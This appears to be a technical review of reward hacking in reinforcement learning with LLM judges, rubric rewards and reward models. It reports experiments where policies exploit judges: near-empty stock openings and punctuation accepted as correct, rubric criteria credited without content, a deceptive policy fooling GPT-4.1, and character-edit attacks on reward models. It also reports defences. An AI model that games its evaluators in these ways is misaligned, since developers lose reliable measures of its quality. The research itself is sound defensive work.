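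Policies trained with short-verdict judges also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 Elo points by the end of the run compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. These averages depend on each run's last checkpoint, and the ratings fluctuate. In a separate comparison with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy trained with the reasoning judge lost 76 points between steps 450 and 460 alone. But its overall decline was much larger. Its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

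With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. This fits Kenton and colleagues' argument that hacking gets worse as the policy outgrows the judge. But with a short-verdict judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450, so the size gap can't be the only cause.

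Larger judges generally trained better policies, as they had in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached its highest peak, 1,719, with the 14-billion-parameter short-verdict judge. The trend was less regular among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge had a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 versus 1,451).

More training sometimes made a judge worse as a reward. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps of its own GRPO training and used each version to train a policy. Between steps 250 and 300, the judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the step-250 version produced the better policy. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest static accuracy could therefore lead to a worse policy.

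A policy could earn a high gold rating with repetitive, unoriginal stories. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the short-verdict judge reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold evaluator compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't detect repetition across prompts. Stories from the policy trained with the matching reasoning judge repeated fewer lines, although they also converged on a style.

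*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a different symptom in creative writing, where policies add explanations or praise of their own work to the text. With a generative reward model, these additions were on average about a seventh as long as with a scalar one, and whole responses were about 30% shorter. The two policies were also trained with different algorithms, so the reward model may not be the only cause of the difference.

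Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared peak stories from the two kinds of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings, one with 4-billion-parameter judges and one with 14-billion-parameter judges, and preferred the short-verdict policy's story in 42 of 80 cases. They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which policy writes better, but it also casts doubt on the size of the short-verdict policy's lead. The gold ratings imply that this policy should win about 69% of comparisons in the 4-billion setting and 82% in the 14-billion setting. It won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), and both 95% intervals lie below the implied rates. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing each policy's peak by its gold rating, which favours checkpoints that the gold evaluator happened to overrate.

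### Why the two rankings differ

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | Reasons at length; different family from the judges | Short verdict; same family as the judges |
| Training of reasoning judges | Copied gold reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
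| Signal to the policy | Score from 0 to 9, in the main runs | Which of two stories is better |
| Optimiser | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

Differences in how the judges were trained explain some of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges most resemble the ones that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, and those also led to hacking. Raychev and colleagues could not have trained their judges to copy their gold evaluator's reasoning, because it doesn't write any. They did try training a 4-billion-parameter judge to copy reasoning from Qwen3 32B, but its static accuracy was only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% from GRPO, so they used GRPO.

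The results for short-verdict judges are harder to reconcile, because these judges failed with every policy in Liu and colleagues' study but mostly held up in Raychev and colleagues'. A difference in optimisation pressure could explain part of this. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts per step, or about 177,000 stories in 460 steps. Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so their longest runs involved at least 1.2 million responses, about seven times as many. When Raychev and colleagues used a short-verdict judge with online DPO and loosened the limit on how far the policy could move, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. If loosening the limit still improved the stories, the policy may not yet have been optimised far enough for the judge's errors to outweigh its guidance.

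Pairwise comparison probably isn't the cause, since Liu and colleagues found the same ranking whether the judges compared pairs or gave scores. The task may matter, because a general instruction often contains requirements that a judge can check by reasoning, whereas the quality of a story is largely a matter of taste. But reasoning made the story judges more accurate on the fixed test, so the task alone doesn't explain why policies trained with those judges were worse.

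Another explanation is that a policy does best under the gold evaluator when its judge resembles that evaluator. This is an inference from comparing the two designs, and neither study tests it. Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator reasons at length, and gold reward kept rising only when the judge had learned to reproduce its high-effort reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator gives short verdicts, and the better judges were smaller models from the same family, fine-tuned in the same way. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that, as the policy's stories become less like the training data, fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. The gold evaluator and the short-verdict judges might share those preferences.

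A judge that closely copies the gold evaluator has few mistakes of its own for a policy to exploit, but it shares the gold evaluator's undeserved bonuses, such as the one for confident phrasing in the earlier example. On this account, the Llama policy's refusals exploited such a bonus to an extreme, and the more closely a judge copies the gold evaluator, the less reliably a rising gold curve indicates better quality.

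Some of the evidence is harder to explain. The Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, so the weakness the policy exploited was not specific to one gold evaluator. The second judge in the creative-writing study was also a Qwen3 model giving short verdicts, yet it showed no clear preference for the policies trained with short-verdict judges. A shared format and model family may not be enough to produce that preference without the same fine-tuning.

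Reasoning can also help when the gold reward isn't a model. In Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment, hacking began later when the judge reasoned, but it still occurred.

Researchers could test the inference fairly easily by rescoring saved responses from both studies, using a gold evaluator that reasons, one that doesn't, and a sample of people. If the ranking of the judges changed with the gold evaluator, the likely reason would be resemblance between judge and evaluator. The human scores would show whether either ranking reflected quality.

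### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges trained only with a reward for correct verdicts did poorly, possibly because that reward doesn't teach them to have good reasons for their verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B. RRM-32B comes from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which trains judges by reinforcement learning on their verdicts. Their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other on all three standard tests. When each was used to train a Qwen3 8B policy, the proxy reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average performance on a range of benchmarks improved with Qwen3 14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

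To find out why, Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference reasons for each label and to check the judges' reasoning against them. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written explanations, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3 14B's. RRM-32B's rate was also higher on the other two tests. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained against that judge would learn to use bullet points.

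Training on verdicts alone could make this worse. It raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues instead reward the judge only when its verdict is correct and a second model finds that its reasons match the reference. This cut the share to 29.2%.

They then trained Qwen3 8B policies with each version of the judge. The starting policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks. It reached 59.1 with the untuned 14-billion-parameter judge, 59.4 with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 with the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons. Training on verdicts alone therefore doesn't always ruin a judge as a reward. In the best run, the whole gain came from three tests of general conversation, including Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Scores for maths,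 science, coding and precise instruction-following all fell slightly. Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy also did very well on Arena-Hard, so people need to check the gains or at least read the responses.

The share of all verdicts that were both correct and supported by matching reasons predicted policy performance far better than accuracy did. Its correlation with the benchmark average was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, some of them variants of the same model, so the exact values mean little. The RRM-32B result is still a strong reason not to choose a reasoning judge by its accuracy alone.

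Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran a similar experiment with reasons that people had written. They split each human explanation into separate points and measured how many of them the judge's own list of reasons recovered. Before training, the judge recovered 25%. Training on verdicts alone reduced this to 21%, and the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones raised recovery to 37%.

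The policy trained with the new judge also scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 69.1% in creative writing compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts the difference was small, at 21.2% and 19.1%. Rewarding the judge for its reasons but not its verdicts failed, because its verdicts then contradicted its reasoning.

Checking a judge's reasons requires reference reasons to compare them with. Human explanations are scarce and expensive, and when a language model writes the references instead, as it did for most of Lai and colleagues' training data, the judge can inherit that model's mistakes. Even the strongest models that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the points people had made.

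## Splitting the reward into a list of criteria

A rubric reward scores a response against a list of criteria fixed in advance, instead of letting a reasoning judge choose the criteria. A developer can see which criteria earned a response its reward, but the reward may still be easy to exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies hacked a short-verdict judge even though it was given criteria written by the gold evaluator.

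### From criteria to a reward

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Expert time is expensive, so most training rubrics come from language models. The judge usually reads the response and the whole list in one call and answers yes or no to each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the answers into a reward with a normalised weighted sum:

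R = (Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable ones) / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here g is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The weight w is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric and both responses are invented.

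| Criterion | Weight | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | Yes | No |
| Advises regular feeds | 2 | Yes | No |
| Advises light clothing | 2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −3 | No | No |

The long response earns 11 of 16 points (0.69) and the short one earns 10 (0.63), even though the long response omits what the parent most needs to know. For the short response to score higher, the urgent-care criterion would need a weight above 6, the combined weight of the three easy criteria that only the long response meets. Outweighing the easy criteria is harder in real rubrics, which have many more of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' sample of 500 prompts had about 26 criteria per prompt.

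Training also favours easy criteria, since each adds the same reward however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

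### Judging errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge marks a criterion incorrectly. For the bread question, the judge might accept a passing mention of gluten as an explanation of what gluten does. The reward can also go wrong when the judge marks every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. If no criterion covers false claims, the mistake about salt does not lower response A's score.

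A better judge with the same rubric can reveal mistakes in how the original judge applied it, but will miss whatever the rubric omits. Finding those omissions requires an evaluator that doesn't use the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran both tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science questions, using RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold evaluator. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics.

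The exploitation rate measures judging errors by comparing checkpoints 25 steps apart. It is the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8, the rate is 40%. To look for gaps in the rubric, the same three models also rated responses from 1 to 7 without seeing it.

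| Measure | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical and science | 83% and 76% | 92% and 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| Last HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |
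| Change in overall rating without the rubric, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall rating without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher rewards from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount.

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors of this kind as the other judge, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Across both judges, 36% of the errors involved a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

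Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of responses marked by medical and science experts, the strong judge and the panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with the experts about equally well (both had F1 scores of about 80 out of 100). The weak judge scored 76 on the medical responses and 75 on the science ones, so the evidence against it is stronger.

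Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the proxy reward peaked at or near the end of the run. But the difference measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

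A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers to medical questions, it preferred the policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

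The rubrics' contents suggest why. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. During training, the policy's pass rate rose from 28% to 43% on the presence criteria and fell from 52% to 50% on the others. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76%, on presence, so the policy's steady HealthBench score under the strong judge doesn't show that its answers stayed good.

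The prompt for the ratings without a rubric also singled out conciseness and told the judges to count false claims, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar comparison with two other judges. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy to one trained on a rubric. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 90% of the pairs it decided, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1%. The harm is therefore much better established in medicine than in science.

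### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reasoned that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because once a policy learns that a tidy summary satisfies "well-organized", the same trick earns reward at every step. They removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. Within a step, they scored all responses to a prompt against the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stayed comparable.

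They describe the shortened lists as an implicit ensemble, since the policy trains against many slightly different rewards without extra calls to the judge. Unlike an ensemble of separate models, the lists all share one judge, so its errors affect every reward. The policy also trains against one list at a time, which has an effect closer to averaging the rewards than to taking their minimum.

Dropping criteria at random doesn't change how two responses compare on average over many steps, but it makes the training signal noisier when a response's lead depends on fewer criteria. Suppose two responses each score 6 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion worth 6 and the other because of six criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 3, but the first is always either 0 or 6, while the second usually falls between 2 and 4. This noise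 should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses to other prompts against those prompts' rubrics to produce the gold score. The table shows the largest policy's gold scores as percentages.

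| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. All three science runs peaked near step 200, and the peaks were at most 2.3 points higher with dropout. By step 600, gold reward had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout's advantage persisted when training was extended to two passes through the data. The method therefore mainly helps a developer who might train too long.

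Dropping 60% of the criteria left the medical score slightly below that of the run without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also did worse than no intervention, with a late score of 27.0.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which weakens dropout. If each of two duplicates has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. Late gold scores rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of policy size and subject. The largest gain, 25.9 against 23.1, is doubtful. That combination is the only one with two runs of each method, and the comparison uses only the later pair. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 against 25.1.

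### Grouping criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, one group might contain urgent care, warning signs and avoiding ibuprofen, with a weight of 10, and the other might contain the three pieces of home-care advice, with a weight of 6. The long response would then earn 6/16, or 0.38, and the short one 10/16, or 0.63.

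ProRubic also has a language model rewrite each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, such as a rule that delaying urgent care fails the whole group. The score is still a weighted sum over the groups, so a response can compensate for failing one group by passing another.

The experiments trained Qwen3 policies for 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, with Doubao-mini as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the policies two scores. Coverage uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in the text. The table gives the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

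| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the limit on response length recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. The results therefore support no longer rewarding each criterion separately, but they don't show that the criteria must all be met together.

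In a second set of medical runs, ProRubric made the decline in appropriateness slower and smaller. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end. There was no peak to move, because appropriateness did not rise above its starting value at any checkpoint under either method.

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could have favoured the method. Using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than 2 points, and the version with the original wording doesn't have this overlap. On HealthBench's physician labels, the judge's agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Comparisons without a rubric were inconclusive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained one in medicine, but GPT-5.6-luna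 preferred the untrained policy in 80% of the pairs it decided.

The effect also depends on the subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

### Repairing the rubric before training

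Grouping can't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing requirements by attacking each rubric before training. One language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task. If the response gets full marks, a second model, which can't see the rubric, checks whether the supposed defect is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the revision preserves the valid criteria.

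For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks until the repair added a criterion for the location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% static accuracy across nine sets of response pairs, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

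Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 user queries, using GPT-4.1-mini to mark responses against the criteria. GPT-4.1 judged the final policies, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method.

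These runs have no gold curve, so we can't tell whether repair delays the peak, raises it or prevents a decline. The final judge comes from the same family as the training judge and may share its errors. It is also the model that Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy fooled on Arena-Hard, one of the three benchmarks used here. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence about reward hacking as indirect.

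### Revising the rubric during training

An attacker may not anticipate everything a policy will learn to exploit. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the rubric in stages, using the policy's own responses. It focuses on cases where the judge gives credit for content the response doesn't contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and a criterion required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

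To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the edit, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. A judge that relied on the required content would have withdrawn credit in nearly all of these cases.

MetaRubric changes the reward in three main ways:

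- For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores counts.
- After each stage, types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight. Limits on the changes stop a minor requirement from outweighing an essential one.
- A language model proposes clearer wording for criteria. A proposal takes effect only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is still the same.

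The full method also trains on altered versions of the prompts. For most tasks, it adds a reward for responses that a small language model can use to answer factual questions.

PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, has labelled answers, so accuracy can be measured without a judge. MetaRubric's accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's across three policies. Much of that gain was available from changing the optimiser, since MetaRubric led the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. On HealthBench-Hard, where GPT-5.5 was the judge, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy scored 13.0 with MetaRubric, 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.3 with the best alternative algorithm.

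Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric, which they kept fixed. This policy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained policy's 8.8. They suggest that revising the rubric helps because the revisions follow the policy's errors as those errors change. If so, a developer has to revise the rubric during each training run instead of reusing one from an earlier run.

Fan and Yoon plotted rewards over the course of training only for a fixed rubric, where the proxy reward rose as a three-model panel's score fell. For MetaRubric, they report only scores at the end of training, from one run per setting. Its final policy scored better than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, but these scores don't show whether MetaRubric's gold reward had peaked earlier in training.

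## Probing a judge, repairing it and deciding when to stop

*Rubric Armor* attacks each rubric before training by writing a bad response designed to pass it. A developer can test a judge or a scalar reward model in a similar way, using responses whose correct verdict she already knows. The test takes far less compute than a training run and lets her repair a weakness before she trains a policy against it.

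### Testing a judge before training

Some test responses should always fail, such as a blank, a lone punctuation mark, an introduction with no solution, the question repeated back, or a good answer to a different question. The developer records how often the judge accepts each one over several hundred prompts.

Other test responses reword, reorder or reformat an original answer without changing its meaning. The verdict should stay the same, so she records how often it changes. Changes from "No" to "Yes" on wrong answers matter most, because they increase a policy's reward.

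She should record the highest acceptance rate for any single worthless response as well as the average. Suppose a judge always rejects nine of the ten worthless responses but accepts the tenth on 60% of prompts. The average is 6%, yet a policy that solves 40% of the problems would earn more reward by giving the tenth response every time. Even a low acceptance rate can do harm on hard prompts, where an honest attempt earns almost no reward. If the judge accepts none of 300 worthless responses, the true rate could be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

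A scalar reward model has no acceptance threshold, so testing it requires comparing scores. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edit a response that people rejected and count the edit as a success if the response then outscores the one people preferred. They also insert an unrelated sentence into a good response and count any rise in its score as a success.

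The inserted sentence raised the score from their ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model only 2.3% of the time. But a long search for small edits to characters and words succeeded on 93% of the rejected responses. Word swaps proposed by a language model succeeded on 99%, though a swapped word can change the meaning, so some of those responses may really have improved. The searches typically took dozens of edits, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a shorter search can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

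### Near-empty answers that passed

Even the simplest worthless responses can ruin a training run in which the judge is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy answered questions from a general reasoning dataset. The judge, the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, compared each response with a reference answer and output "Yes" or "No".

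The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its responses were the same two-word phrase, which introduced a solution without giving one. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 12 judges with ten worthless responses on five sets of questions, about 18,000 in total. Four of the responses were blanks or punctuation marks, and six were stock openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate and its highest rate for any one response on any one question set. The last column shows accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of judges that have a reference answer.

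| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
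| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Qwen2.5 72B was as accurate as GPT-4o on ordinary answers but accepted worthless ones more than four times as often, a weakness that VerifyBench accuracy would not have revealed. The worst case also matters, because General-Verifier accepted worthless answers 9.7% of the time on average but accepted one of them on 87% of one question set.

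Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest worthless responses, but it was useless as a judge because it hardly agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary ones. Acceptance of worthless responses rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and output "Yes" because the two match, whatever the policy wrote. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 Sonnet do this. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports the idea. On open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and there a judge often needs the question to decide whether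 two answers mean the same thing.

Zhou's judge, which had no reference answer, became much harder to fool when it had to write its own answer first. If a judge has a reference answer, writing its own as well adds little and may distract it from the response.

Asking for reasoning did not reliably help either. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

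### Adding the failures to the judge's training data

To repair the judges, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it "No". These sentences resemble the stock openings used in the test, but none is identical to any of them. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to make the Master-RM judges.

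The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the original 160,000 examples. The added examples reduced the average acceptance rate from 1.1% to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human verdicts hardly changed. Ordinary training on the task had already produced most of the improvement over the untuned model, which accepted 12.6%.

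A repaired judge also needs to be tested on exploits that nobody had in mind during the repair. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for new phrases similar to the English openings, and GPT-4o accepted them on 5% to 26% of questions on average, depending on the question set. They report these results only for GPT-4o, so we don't know whether the repaired judges would have rejected the phrases. They also didn't train a policy against a repaired judge. Rejecting empty answers is not enough, because the policies in Wang's experiment fooled their judges with fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes.

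Protection against one kind of exploit often doesn't extend to another. When Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on examples with unrelated sentences inserted, such insertions then raised the score only 0.03% of the time, but the search for character and word edits still succeeded on 85% of responses. Training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores helped very little. Combining four methods cut the success rate of those edits from 93% to 63%, but swaps proposed by a language model still worked on 97% of responses.

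They also trained Llama 3.1 8B policies against the combined version, with a KL penalty. These policies stayed closer to the starting model than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Judged by Gemini 3 Flash, their responses won by 46% to 43% with the weaker KL penalty and 46% to 40% with the stronger one. The leads are small but statistically significant. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model worse than the ordinary one on held-out preferences, but the policy trained against it was still better.

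### Training a policy to find the exploits

A developer can also have reinforcement learning search for exploits before the real training run. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If the target's score R₁ is above its average for the starting policy's responses to that prompt, the attacker earns:

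R₁ − λR₂

Here R₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1.5 on the target and 1.4 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of −12.5, while one that scores 1.0 and −1.5 gives it 16. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that only the target overrates. If R₁ is not above average, the attacker's reward is lower than for any successful attack.

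The method worked on three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human evaluators confirmed that the response the target scored higher was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs. One target rewarded repetition of the prompt, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Language models confirmed the failures less reliably. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, perhaps because the attacks worked on it too.

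Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the preference data, pairing each as the rejected response with a good one from the starting policy. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attacks stopped working, and further rounds helped little. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar.

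With human preference data, policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one, but the best policy reached during training was only slightly better. Two rounds of the method took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training.

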